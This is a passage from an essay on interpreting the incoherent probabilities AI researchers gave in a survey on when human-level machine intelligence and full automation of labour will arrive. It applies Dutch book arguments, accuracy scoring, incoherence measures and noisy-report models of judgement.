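If she has to enter a probability on a form, she might give the value she considers most likely, 15%. If she reads the HLMI question as a request for her level of confidence, and her credence there is also 0.5, she will answer 50%. Her answers would then match the worked pair even though her credences are coherent.

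This probably doesn't explain the gap between the milestones, since both questions used the same formats and nothing obvious would lead people to report confidence for HLMI but estimate a chance for FAOL. It may be more relevant to the conflict between formats. "How likely is it within 20 years?" can easily sound like a question about the respondent's confidence. Asking when the probability will reach 50% presents it as something that rises over time, which may encourage people to estimate it as they would a trend.

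Neither format makes clear whether respondents should report a credence or estimate an objective chance. De Finetti would have seen no ambiguity, because he denied that objective probabilities exist and, as Berkovitz explains, rejected the idea that subjective probabilities are guesses about them. Most researchers have probably not taken a side on whether objective probabilities exist. Under Lewis's Manifestation principle, writing "the probability is 50%" is evidence that a person believes what the sentence means. If the sentence is about a chance, the answer is direct evidence of a belief about that chance and only indirect evidence of a credence in HLMI.

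Conflicting beliefs about chances are also less puzzling than incoherent credences. Someone could believe that the chances of HLMI and FAOL are 50% and 15% without noticing the conflict, just as someone could believe that a meeting is on Tuesday and that it is on the 5th without noticing that the 5th is a Wednesday. Even a philosopher who thinks incoherent credences are impossible can accept that researchers have inconsistent beliefs like these.

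### A researcher who had never thought about it

A computer vision researcher who has never wondered when HLMI will arrive might open the survey, read the definition and write that there will be a 50% chance of HLMI in 30 years. She may be sincere, but she may also have made up the answer on the spot.

On the betting account, an observer would need to find out whether the respondent would buy or sell, at about 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI arrives within 30 years. She could have a price for the ticket even if she had never considered the question. But if she would buy only below 20 cents and sell only above 70, no single price would represent her confidence. Asking her right after the survey would be a poor test, because she might say "50 cents" just to match what she had written.

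The preference account demands far more. She would have to be indifferent between winning a prize if HLMI arrives within 30 years and winning the same prize if a fair coin lands heads, and her preferences over many other options would have to satisfy the axioms too. No survey could check this, and she would probably fail if she has ever driven across town to save $10 on groceries but refused to make the same trip to save $10 on a computer.

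An interpreter following Lewis would look at what a respondent knows and does. She has seen how quickly machine vision has improved, and she may be deciding whether to save for a retirement 30 years away or what to tell students about their careers. These facts could give her a credence about HLMI even if she had never put it into words. But if she would make the same choices at 20% as at 70%, her choices don't show that her credence is 50%. The interpreter would also consider how she would have answered in a different question format. Changing the format alone doubled the median number of years respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI, so her answer of 30 years may depend heavily on how the question was asked.

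For Eriksson and Hájek, nothing a survey respondent does would settle by definition whether she has a credence. The most useful evidence would be whether, before the survey, she would have been surprised to hear a colleague say that HLMI within 30 years was practically certain, or that it was practically impossible. Surprise at both remarks would suggest that she already had an intermediate degree of confidence in HLMI within that time. It would not show that her credence was 0.5 rather than 0.35. If neither remark would have surprised her, she may have had no credence to report before she took the survey.

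## What a Dutch book shows and what incoherence leaves standing

Suppose a researcher really has a credence of 0.5 in HLMI by 2047 and 0.15 in FAOL by 2047. The best-known argument that she is irrational is that if she trades tickets at prices equal to her credences, a gambler can arrange a Dutch book, a set of trades that loses her money whatever happens. A Dutch book exists for every incoherent set of prices. Philosophers accept this theorem but disagree about what the loss implies about her beliefs.

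### The theorem and its converse

The gambler sells the researcher a $1 HLMI ticket for 50 cents and buys a $1 FAOL ticket from her for 15 cents. If HLMI entails FAOL, there are three possible outcomes:

| By 2047 | HLMI ticket she bought | FAOL ticket she sold | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both HLMI and FAOL | +$0.50 | −$0.85 | −$0.35 |
| FAOL only | −$0.50 | −$0.85 | −$1.35 |
| Neither | −$0.50 | +$0.15 | −$0.35 |

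Each trade is fair by her own probabilities. She has an even chance of gaining or losing 50 cents on the HLMI ticket, and an 85% chance of gaining 15 cents against a 15% chance of losing 85 cents on the FAOL ticket. But together the trades cost her at least 35 cents whatever happens.

Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, states the general result that if a set of betting prices violates the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices. The proof takes the laws one at a time. One law says that the probability of either of two incompatible propositions being true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a bettor prices a ticket on HLMI at 30 cents, a ticket on FAOL without HLMI at 10 cents, and a ticket that pays in either case at 60 cents. A gambler sells her the 60-cent ticket and buys the other two from her for 40 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and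 she loses 20 cents. If she had priced the combined ticket below 40 cents, the gambler could have guaranteed her a loss by reversing every trade.

Conversely, if prices obey the laws of probability, no Dutch book exists at those prices. Some probability function then matches all the prices, and under that function every bet, and so every set of bets, has an expected value of zero. A set that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists. The argument against incoherence depends on this converse because, as Hájek points out, a bad outcome for people who break the laws of probability is no reason to obey them if people who obey them face the same outcome.

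Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, combines the two results. For any prices on a finite number of events, either some probability distribution over the possible outcomes fits all the prices, or some set of bets wins for certain. No distribution fits the prices in the worked pair. The HLMI price requires a probability of 0.50 for "both", and the FAOL price requires "both" and "FAOL only" to add up to 0.15, so "FAOL only" would need a probability of −0.35, which is impossible. The gambler must therefore have a sure win.

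Coherence is a weak requirement in that it allows bets a person can lose but can't win. The median FAOL answer in the fixed-years format was 0% within 10 years. Anyone who traded at that price would give away a ticket that pays out if FAOL arrives by 2033. Ordinary coherence allows this because the person breaks even if FAOL doesn't arrive by then. Nau calls prices strictly coherent if they rule out such bets as well. Hájek adds that the person can consistently say the possible loss doesn't trouble her, since she is certain it won't happen.

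### From a sure loss to irrationality

In Hájek's layout, the argument from the theorem to irrationality has four premises:

1. The researcher's credences match her betting prices.
2. If her prices violate the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
3. If there is such a Dutch book, she is open to a loss whatever happens.
4. If she is open to such a loss, she is irrational.

Only the second premise is a theorem. The simplest objection to the others is that nobody is offering the bets. AI Impacts sent out a questionnaire, and nobody was waiting to bet against the respondents. If the researcher thinks she will never be offered such bets, or plans to refuse them all, her credences won't lose her any money. Hájek compares the bare possibility of a loss to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which only people who go there face but which is hardly a reason to stay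 away. This objection defeats the Dutch book argument if the argument is a warning about her finances, but it doesn't explain why her prices would allow a sure loss.

For the survey, it matters more that the two prices came from different people. A gambler would have to sell the HLMI ticket to one respondent and buy the FAOL ticket from another. The two respondents would together lose at least 35 cents, but neither would face a certain loss. The HLMI respondent gains 50 cents if HLMI arrives, and the FAOL respondent keeps 15 cents if FAOL doesn't. Hájek reports a similar example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a husband and wife are jointly open to a Dutch book because they disagree, although neither is irrational. Christensen used the couple to argue that one person's opinions at different times need not be coherent with each other either. The same goes for a researcher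 who works out a new number whenever someone asks. If she never holds both prices at once, a gambler can't use them against her at any one moment.

Even if one person does hold both prices, two bets that are each fair may not be fair together. The third premise assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. Hájek gives the example of someone who needs a bus ticket. Two small prizes may each be worth little to her because neither covers the fare, but together they cover it. Defenders can't simply exclude such cases, because a person's only incoherent prices might be for bets whose values affect each other in this way.

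This objection seems weak for the worked pair. A dollar won or lost in 2047 is unlikely to matter much to a researcher, so holding an HLMI ticket should hardly change what a FAOL ticket is worth to her. She would probably refuse the package if she saw it laid out, but only because she would notice that the HLMI ticket never pays unless the FAOL ticket does, which means that one of her prices is mistaken.

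The fourth premise is too strong as it stands, because accepting a sure loss is not always irrational. Water is necessarily H₂O, so a bet that it isn't H₂O is bound to lose, but a person who hasn't studied chemistry can reasonably doubt this. Likewise, a respondent might doubt that HLMI entails FAOL because she isn't sure that "every task" includes whole jobs. She therefore sees a fourth possible outcome, HLMI without FAOL, in which the two trades earn her 65 cents.

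But a little doubt isn't enough to make her coherent. Suppose she is 10% confident that HLMI will arrive by 2047 without FAOL. The gambler then also buys a 10-cent ticket from her on that outcome. She has spent 50 cents and received 25, and her winnings can never exceed what she owes the gambler, so she loses at least 25 cents. For 50% and 15% to be coherent, she would have to be at least 35% confident of HLMI without FAOL.

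In other work, Hájek reverses the argument. If the researcher *sells* the HLMI ticket for 50 cents and *buys* the FAOL ticket for 15 cents, both trades are still fair by her numbers, and she gains at least 35 cents whatever happens. Anyone with incoherent prices can make a sure gain like this, and no one with coherent prices can. If the sure loss counts against incoherence, the sure gain seems to count equally in its favour.

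Hájek solves this by considering every bet that a person regards as fair *or better*. Someone who prices heads and tails at 50 cents each would gladly buy both tickets at 45 cents, for a sure gain of 10 cents. So coherent people can have sure gains too. But only incoherent people, such as the researcher, can face a sure loss from a set of bets they regard as fair or better.

### Whether prices measure confidence

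The first premise, that credences match betting prices, faces a separate difficulty. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) argues that a bet can change the confidence it is supposed to measure. A person may be fairly sure of falling asleep tonight, but if she bets on it, she might lie awake trying to win. The offer of a bet can also give her a reason to change her mind before she accepts, if the person offering it seems to know more than she does. Ramsey had already noticed the problem and compared it to measuring an electric field with a charge that alters the field.

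According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, a person should buy a ticket on a proposition A only if its price is no higher than

P(A would be true if she bet on it | she has the opportunity to bet on it).

This equals her plain credence in A only if betting wouldn't affect A and the opportunity to bet tells her nothing about A.

Suppose a senior manager at a leading AI company offers to sell the researcher an HLMI ticket for 50 cents. The researcher may suspect that the manager knows of some obstacle, lower her credence to 0.35 and decline. If the manager then offers to buy a FAOL ticket for 15 cents, she may suspect that FAOL is more likely than she thought and decline again. Each offer changes the credence that the manager hoped to exploit, so she avoids the Dutch book. But her credences before the offers were still 0.5 for HLMI and 0.15 for FAOL.

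A defender of the betting account could say that the researcher was disposed to trade at those prices until the offers changed her mind. Some dispositions vanish when tested. For example, a wire can be disposed to conduct electricity even if a circuit-breaker would cut in as soon as anything touched it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive but doubt that it works when the interference is so common, since a bet offer can carry information about almost any proposition. They also consider imagining a bettor who is outside the actual world and so can't influence it. But we would have to know what the researcher believes to tell whether we had imagined the right bettor, so the bets would no longer explain her beliefs.

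Prices also fall if a dollar will be worth less after HLMI arrives, but this can't make someone with coherent credences value the HLMI ticket above the FAOL ticket. Take again the researcher who would pay only 33 cents for the HLMI ticket, despite a credence of 0.5, because a dollar would be worth half as much to her in a world with HLMI. If she also gives a probability of 0.1 to FAOL only and 0.4 to neither, her credence in FAOL is 0.6 and her fair price for the FAOL ticket is

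(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ $0.47.

Both prices are well below her credences, but they are in the right order. They stay in that order for any other values of a dollar, as long as money is never worth less than nothing, because the FAOL ticket pays whenever the HLMI ticket does and sometimes when it doesn't. Worries about money after HLMI therefore can't explain the worked pair. But if money became worthless once machines could do every job, the sure loss would matter to the researcher only if neither milestone arrived.

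Defenders of the Dutch book argument could state the bets in units of what the bettor values instead of money. But as Hájek observes, philosophers usually define those units through the representation theorems that derive credences from preferences. Anyone who accepts those theorems already has an argument for coherence and doesn't need the Dutch book.

### Valuing one thing in two ways

Many defenders of the argument think these objections take the gambler too literally. Ramsey argued that a person who violates the laws of probability would make choices that depended on how the options were described, which he called absurd. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt develop the same idea, arguing that the sure loss only dramatises an inconsistency that would be there even if nobody placed a bet.

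An HLMI ticket and a ticket that pays $1 if FAOL arrives without HLMI together pay $1 if FAOL arrives and nothing otherwise, exactly like a FAOL ticket. The researcher values the HLMI ticket alone at 50 cents, so she should value the pair at 50 cents or more. But she values the same payments at 15 cents when someone describes them as "a FAOL ticket". Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency".

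The format conflict is an even simpler example. Someone who would answer "20 years" when asked for the date at which HLMI becomes 50% likely, but "30%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, values the same ticket at both 50 and 30 cents. Because only one ticket is involved, the conflict can't come from failing to add up a bundle or overlooking an entailment between milestones.

On this reading it doesn't matter that no gambler exists, but two of the other difficulties remain. The researcher still has to value the bundle by adding up its parts and recognise that it is equivalent to the FAOL ticket. Hájek asks whether failing to see this equivalence is an inconsistency or merely a lack of logical insight. For the survey, what we call this failure matters less than what respondents could see, and people who never saw both questions had little opportunity to compare them.

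Christensen's more basic objection is that if the "Bayesian Thought Police" tortured everyone who violated the laws of probability, violating them would be unwise, but the torture wouldn't show that incoherent beliefs were defective *as beliefs*. Valuing one ticket in two ways is likewise a fault in a person's preferences. But if she is more confident of HLMI than of something HLMI entails, the fault seems to lie in her confidence, whatever she would buy.

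### The argument from accuracy

De Finetti also gave an argument for coherence that uses a score instead of bets. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, note that de Finetti's two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned the scoring argument into a defence of coherence based on the accuracy of beliefs rather than on what they lead people to do.

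These are the scores for the worked pair and for a person with a credence of 0.325 in both milestones:

| By 2047 | HLMI 0.50, FAOL 0.15 | HLMI 0.325, FAOL 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
| Both HLMI and FAOL | 0.9725 | 0.9113 |
| FAOL only | 0.9725 | 0.5613 |
| Neither | 0.2725 | 0.2113 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in every case, by at least 0.061. This is an example of accuracy dominance. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set can be beaten in this way. The researcher can therefore tell, without knowing anything about the future of AI, that her credences are further from the truth than they need to be.

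The result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we add up plain distances instead of squared ones, the worked pair and the coherent pair both have a total error of 1.35 when both milestones arrive and 0.65 when neither does. No other pair beats 0.50 and 0.15 in both cases, so strict dominance disappears. But plain distance is a poor measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 60% confident of HLMI expects an error of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, but only 0.40 if she reports 1. Under a *strictly proper* score, such as squared distance, anyone with coherent credences expects to do best by keeping them. Schervish and colleagues give conditions under which other strictly proper scores can replace squared distance.

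Accuracy dominance seems to meet Christensen's objection better than any bet does, because it identifies a fault in the credences themselves. But it applies only to credences that one person holds together. If one respondent has a credence of 0.5 in HLMI and another has 0.15 in FAOL, no alternative number would give either of them a better score under every possible outcome.

### Which answer to change

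Neither argument shows that 50% is wrong for HLMI or that 15% is wrong for FAOL. A credence of 0.5 in HLMI is coherent with any credence in FAOL from 0.5 to 1, and a credence of 0.15 in FAOL is coherent with any credence in HLMI from 0 to 0.15. The researcher has to change something, but coherence alone doesn't determine what to change.

In his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, Savage complained that an inconsistency can typically be removed in many ways, "among which the theory gives no guidance for choosing" (quoted in Lindley, Tversky and Brown, *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, 1978). He observed that people tend to keep the opinions they feel sure of and give up the others, but he knew of no theory that made "sure" and "unsure" less vague.

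In an example from Lindley and colleagues, one of them estimated the chances that another would die of heart failure (33%), cancer (27%), any other disease (23%) or unnatural causes (12%). These add up to 95%, and the laws of probability don't determine where the missing 5% belongs. It could all go to cancer, or all to unnatural causes. Nau's method, which looks for coherent numbers close to the originals, spreads it almost evenly when every estimate has the same weight. But Nau thinks a person should revise such numbers by reconsidering them, and offers the calculation as a way to explore the options.

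Accuracy dominance doesn't single out 32.5% for both milestones, since several other pairs also beat the worked pair whatever happens, such as 31% for both or 36% for both. The researcher doesn't have to choose any of these pairs. If she has thought carefully about HLMI and had barely considered FAOL, raising FAOL to 50% may well be the most reasonable correction. This doesn't guarantee a better score, since her score will worsen from 0.2725 to 0.50 if neither milestone arrives. Her evidence can still favour the change, just as evidence can favour a forecast that might turn out badly.

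### How incoherent the answers are

A researcher who gives 50% and 49% is incoherent, and so is one who gives 50% and 15%. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, distinguishes such cases by dividing the sure loss by the amount at risk. The sure loss alone isn't enough, because it grows with the number of tickets traded. If a gambler trades 100 tickets of each kind instead of one, the second researcher loses $35 instead of 35 cents but is no less coherent.

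In the worked pair, the researcher could lose 50 cents on the HLMI ticket and 85 cents on the FAOL ticket, so she puts up $1.35. The gambler could lose 50 cents and 15 cents, or $0.65 in all. This gives two measures:

Rate of loss = 0.35 / 1.35 ≈ 26%

Rate of profit = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 54%.

If *g* is the gap between the two credences, the rate of loss is g/(1 + g) and the rate of profit is g/(1 − g). The gambler can't improve on either rate by trading unequal numbers of the two kinds of ticket.

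Another approach measures how far the credences are from the nearest coherent ones. For the worked pair, the nearest coherent credences are 0.325 and 0.325, and the squared distance is 0.175² + 0.175² ≈ 0.061. This equals the smallest improvement in the accuracy table. No other pair of credences guarantees a larger improvement, so the squared distance is the largest gain in accuracy the researcher could have guaranteed by changing credences.

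The same measures can be worked out for the survey's own figures, if we treat each pair as one person's credences:

| Pair of answers | Gap in points | Rate of loss | Rate of profit | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked pair, 2047: 50% and 15% | 35 | 26% | 54% | 0.061 |
| Average HLMI and FAOL answers, 2043: 34.7% and 12.3% | 22.4 | 18% | 29% | 0.025 |
| HLMI within 20 years, medians in the two formats: 50% and 30% | 20 | 17% | 25% | 0.020 |
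| Average HLMI and FAOL answers, 2033: 18.3% and 6.0% | 12.3 | 11% | 14% | 0.008 |

The HLMI and FAOL dates are much further apart than the dates from the two formats, but by these measures the conflict over FAOL in 2043 is only slightly worse than the conflict between formats. The published dates make the FAOL conflict look larger because they mark when each curve reaches 50%, and a flat curve takes a long time to rise a few percentage points.

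All three measures rank these pairs in the same order because each depends only on the gap. With more credences, the measures can disagree. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), Schervish and colleagues consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, with prices of 60, 70 and 20 cents. The gambler gets the best rate of profit, 43%, by ignoring the 20-cent ticket. If that ticket cost 10 cents instead, the best rate would be the same, but the total price would fall from $1.50 to $1.40 and the squared distance from 0.083 to 0.055. Julia Staffel, a philosopher who works on imperfect reasoners, argues that a measure should reflect the overall incoherence of a set of credences, which a measure based only on the most profitable bets can miss.

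Becoming less incoherent doesn't always make a person more accurate, but De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of doing so guarantee it. One is moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences. If the researcher goes halfway, to about 0.41 for HLMI and 0.24 for FAOL, her score improves in all three cases. Keeping HLMI at 0.50 and raising FAOL to 0.45 would make her far less incoherent, but would worsen her score if neither milestone arrives.

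A person's exposure to Dutch books is also a poor guide to how well she will act. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts that any exposure is a sure sign that her credences guide action worse than they could. But the *degree* of exposure doesn't measure the quality of the actions those credences recommend. A researcher with the worked pair might make sensible career decisions, while someone who is coherently 99% confident of HLMI within a year might give away her savings.

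### What the conflict undermines

Incoherence does the most damage when someone uses the answers together. Suppose a pension planner wants to know how likely it is that every job will be automatable by 2047 while some tasks still need people. This is the probability of FAOL without HLMI, and subtracting the HLMI answer from the FAOL answer gives 15% − 50% = −35%. If the planner instead asks how likely HLMI is, given that FAOL has arrived, dividing the HLMI answer by the FAOL answer gives 0.50/0.15, or about 333%. The arithmetic is correct, but the results are meaningless as probabilities.

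Coherent answers place limits on further probabilities. As Nau explains, these limits are the lowest and highest probabilities that a new event gets from the distributions that fit a person's prices. If we know only that her credence in HLMI is 0.5, her credence in FAOL without HLMI must be between 0 and 0.5. If we know only that her credence in FAOL is 0.15, the range is 0 to 0.15. No distribution fits both answers, so together they give no range. A planner can use either answer alone, or revise them first, but can't treat the pair as a joint forecast.

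Some probabilistic reasoning is still useful to an incoherent person. Suppose someone gives 30% to both milestones by 2047, 30% to FAOL only and 20% to neither. These add up to 80%, so a gambler can pay her 80 cents for three tickets that together are certain to return $1, a profit of 25%. Suppose she then prices a bet on FAOL that is called off if HLMI arrives. The ordinary formula for a conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, or 60 cents. A result proved by Schervish and colleagues implies that any price between about 43 and 71 cents leaves the gambler's best rate of profit at 25%, so she can follow the formula without making her position worse.

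Other uses of the answers don't require a joint forecast. If neither milestone arrives by 2047, a credence of 0.15 in FAOL will have been fairly accurate, whatever the same person thought about HLMI. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Credences of 0.90 in HLMI and 0.95 in FAOL are coherent, but if neither milestone arrived by 2047, their total score would be 1.71, more than six times as bad as the worked pair's 0.27.

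Incoherent answers can also be evidence about the world. Lindley and colleagues make a similar point about a meteorologist who forecasts a two-thirds chance of rain on days when it rains only half the time. The forecasts are still informative to anyone who knows to read "two-thirds" as "one half".

A Dutch book also doesn't show that the researcher has no credences. The argument assumes that she has credences and that they match her prices, and concludes that they don't fit together. If her credence in FAOL is really 0.5 and she wrote 15% by mistake, only her answers are incoherent, and she would refuse to sell a FAOL ticket for 15 cents.

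## Reading the answers as noisy reports of underlying credences

The noisy-report reading applies the most charitable explanation of an incoherent answer, that the respondent slipped, to the whole survey. On this reading, every respondent has coherent credences in HLMI and FAOL, and their answers differ from those credences only by random error, or read-out noise. Haste, rounding or a passing thought about surgeons could push an answer up or down. If so, just as a bathroom scale can give two readings for the same weight, a researcher can give conflicting answers without having conflicting credences.

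### The surveyor's problem

Lindley and colleagues compare a person who states probabilities to a surveyor. A surveyor's readings all contain small errors, so the angles of a measured triangle might add up to 181 degrees. The surveyor then looks for positions for the triangle's corners that obey the laws of geometry and fit the readings as well as possible.

In their model, a person has a coherent set of "true" probabilities, π, but states a set of probabilities, *q*, that may be incoherent. An investigator, who may be someone else or the same person thinking more carefully, sees only *q* and tries to estimate π. Lindley and colleagues call this the internal approach, as opposed to an external approach in which the investigator uses the answers to revise his own forecast.

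Their example is a meteorologist who gives a probability of 0.4 to rain on the first day, 0.8 to rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both. The first two numbers imply 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for both days. Any of the three answers could be wrong, so the investigator needs assumptions about the errors. Suppose they are independent, follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero and have the same typical size, and that the investigator has no prior opinion about π. The best estimates are then approximately the coherent values that minimise the sum of squared differences,

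Σ (qᵢ − πᵢ)².

This least-squares rule changes all three of the meteorologist's probabilities, to about 0.35, 0.78 and 0.27. The probability of rain on both days changes the most.

### Reconciling 50% and 15%

For the worked pair, let *h* be the researcher's true credence in HLMI and *f* her true credence in FAOL. The investigator minimises

(0.50 − h)² + (0.15 − f)², with f at least as large as h,

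and the answer is 0.325 for both. These are also the nearest coherent credences that she could adopt if her credences really were 0.50 and 0.15. On the noisy-report reading, however, 0.325 is an estimate of the credence she already has in each milestone, so it can be mistaken.

The estimate depends heavily on what the investigator assumes about the errors:

| Assumption about the errors | Estimated credence in both milestones |
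|---|---|
| Same typical size for both answers | 32.5% |
| Twice as large for FAOL | 43% |
| Twice as large for HLMI | 22% |
| Same typical size on a log-odds scale | 30% |

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[p/(1 − p)], a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 1. Lindley and colleagues often prefer it because people tend to be more exact, in absolute terms, about probabilities near 0 or 1 than about those near one half. They estimated the size of the errors by asking one person to give a range around each probability and assuming that wider ranges meant larger errors. The AI survey didn't collect ranges, so it provides no basis for giving the two answers equal weight.

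Even a compromise between the answers depends on assuming that errors follow a normal curve. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, a later article on combining several people's opinions, illustrates the advantages of t-distributions, which allow for occasional large errors. If the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, the t-distribution with the most frequent large errors, and half of them are smaller than 10 points, the most likely values for the researcher's shared credence are about 47% and 18%, and 32.5% is less likely than either. One of her answers is probably close to that credence and the other far off, but the calculation doesn't show which.

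### Where the noise could come from

Lindley and colleagues assume that there is noise without explaining it. Costello and Watts, two researchers in Ireland, propose a mechanism. In Costello and Watts (2012), *Surprisingly Rational*, people judge how likely an event is by counting how often it happened in the episodes they remember, but they misread each episode with a small probability *d*. If the event occurred in a proportion *p* of the episodes, people correctly count (1 − d)p of them and wrongly count another d(1 − p). The expected answer is therefore

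(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

This kind of noise pulls answers towards 50%. If *d* is 0.25, a true value of 10% becomes 30% on average, 90% becomes 70%, and 50% stays the same.

To test the idea, Costello and Watts used a law of probability in which the noise should cancel out: P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). They analysed answers from 83 people about 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold", which gave 996 comparisons. In 49% of them, the person committed a conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts. Yet the two sides of the equation differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, however, the average difference was −3.9 points, and later work found predictable deviations for particular pairs of events.

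The individual comparisons varied much more, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Each comparison combines four answers, so if the errors were independent and equally large, the typical error in a single answer was about 13.5 points. With errors of that size, someone who had the same credence in HLMI and FAOL would put HLMI at least 35 points higher about one time in 30. If errors about AI are twice as large, this would happen nearly one time in five. Noise could therefore explain one researcher's answers.

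Nobody remembers episodes of HLMI, however, so a model that also counts imagined cases is easier to apply to the survey. According to Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, people recall or imagine a small number of cases, *N*, and count the number *S* in which the event happens. Because it would be rash to answer "100%" after imagining a single success, they adjust the proportion towards one half:

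answer = (S + β)/(N + 2β),

where β measures how strongly they adjust. Suppose a researcher with β = 1 imagines five futures and HLMI arrives by 2047 in two of them. She answers 3/7, or 43%. On another day she might imagine four such futures and answer 5/7, or 71%, without having changed her underlying view.

This model assumes no misreading, but the expected answer is again (1 − 2d)p + d, with *d* equal to β/(N + 2β). The two models give different predictions for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. To compare them, Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people 40 questions about closely related kinds of English weather, repeating each question three times. When each person's answers were averaged, the sampling model fitted best for 40 people and the misreading model for 18. The evidence from individual answers was less clear, because the sampling model fitted them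 better only if people were assumed to draw small samples.

Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, note that the two models predict the same average judgements but different amounts of variation. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, describe a study whose results are harder to explain with either model. Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans for 78 judgements each about the 2020 presidential election. Under either model, a person's answers for an event and for its opposite should add up to 100% on average, because the noise raises one as much as it lowers the other. The participants violated this rule even when the two judgements were in the same block of questions. A rival model, in which judging one event can change how a person thinks about the next, predicted the answers better than the sampling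 model did.

### Why this noise cannot reverse the averages

If noise follows the formula above, it can't explain the survey averages. Suppose *d* is below one half and is the same for everyone who answers a given question. If their average credence is *c*, their average answer is (1 − 2d)c + d. For HLMI by 2047 the average is 0.50, so

(1 − 2d)c = 0.50 − d = (1 − 2d)/2,

and *c* must be 0.50, however large the noise. If respondents are coherent and HLMI entails FAOL, their average credence in FAOL must be at least 0.50 as well. The average FAOL answer must then also be at least 0.50, because the formula never moves a value from one side of one half to the other. The noise can't turn it into 0.15.

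The argument still works if some people are noisier than others, as long as each person is equally noisy on both questions. Each person's expected answer for FAOL is then at least as high as their expected answer for HLMI, so the same is true of the expected averages. Chance could still reverse two averages that ought to be equal, but not by the 22 points that separate the raw answers for 2043.

Counting individual reversals is a weaker test. Costello and Watts point out that equal noise can reverse the order at most 50% of the time, when the two true values are the same. The survey figures imply that at least 35% of people would have reversed the order, and this minimum is below the 50% limit.

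A defender could reply that the HLMI question is noisier than the FAOL question. Zhu and colleagues discuss a similar proposal for compound events such as "icy and frosty". If people make more errors about compound events than about simple ones, noise raises low probabilities more for the compound event than for its parts, and its average estimate can exceed that of one of its parts.

For the AI survey, the difference in noise would have to be very large. Even if the FAOL answers contain no noise, which is the assumption most favourable to the defender, *d* would have to be about 0.30 for the HLMI question for the average answer of 34.7% for 2043 to reflect an average credence of 12.3%, the same as FAOL's. But an expected answer can't be lower than *d*, and the average HLMI answer for 2033 was only 18.3%. If *d* is the same for both dates, it can't exceed 0.183, so the average credence in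 HLMI by 2043 must be at least 26%, more than twice the figure for FAOL.

Other answers also suggest that this sort of noise is small. In their second weather experiment, Costello and Watts estimated *d* at about 0.25. Noise that large would keep every average between 25% and 75%, but the average for FAOL by 2033 was 6%, and at least half of the respondents answered 0%. In the sampling model with β = 1, someone who rounds to the nearest 5% would need to imagine about 40 futures, all without FAOL, before answering 0%. *d* is then only about 0.02, so the noise hardly changes the average.

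### Noise in stated years

The conflict between question formats is a separate test, because respondents in the fixed-probabilities format state years, which have errors of their own. Their average curve gives HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years, compared with an average of 34.7% in the fixed-years format. Noise in the stated probabilities raises low probabilities, which makes fixed-years timelines look shorter. But the survey's fixed-years timelines are the longer ones, so this noise makes the conflict harder to explain.

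Now suppose the errors are in the years. A researcher who thinks HLMI will become 50% likely in 20 years might write "10" or "40". If people halve and double the true number equally often, the median answer remains 20 and the mean rises to 25. Averaging whole curves, as the survey organisers do, also leaves the midpoint near 20, because about half the curves are too early and half too late. None of these methods would make the fixed-probabilities timelines consistently shorter. The gap would require a systematic bias, with respondents tending to understate either the years in this format or the probabilities in the other.

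### What a bias would have to explain

Lindley and colleagues mention that investigators could extend their model to include bias. A respondent's answer would then be

stated probability = credence + bias + random error.

The worked pair would fit a credence of 50% in both milestones if the FAOL question biased answers down by 35 points, or 15% in both if the HLMI question biased them up by 35 points. A defender therefore needs a reason to think that one question is more biased than the other.

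The sampling model suggests a possible reason. Zhu and colleagues explain that naming examples can influence which cases people call to mind, and can lower the estimated probability when the examples are hard to imagine or recall. The review article *Noise in Cognition* notes that a small mental sample depends on where a person starts. After the questions about single occupations, respondents may have started by imagining futures in which those jobs still needed people, and so given FAOL a lower probability than their credence.

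The organisers could test this by leaving out the occupation questions for randomly chosen respondents. If the average FAOL answer rose to the level of the HLMI answer, the defender would have found the source of the gap. But this wouldn't show which answers were closer to people's credences. The list of occupations might distract people from what they believe about automation in general, or it might remind them of difficulties they believe in but overlook when they read "machine intelligence".

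The defender also needs another bias to explain why the two HLMI formats give conflicting answers, since both use the same definition. A separate adjustment for each question could make almost any set of answers fit coherent credences. The explanation is worth believing only if it predicts something new, such as how much the FAOL answers would change without the list of occupations.

### One curve from two questions

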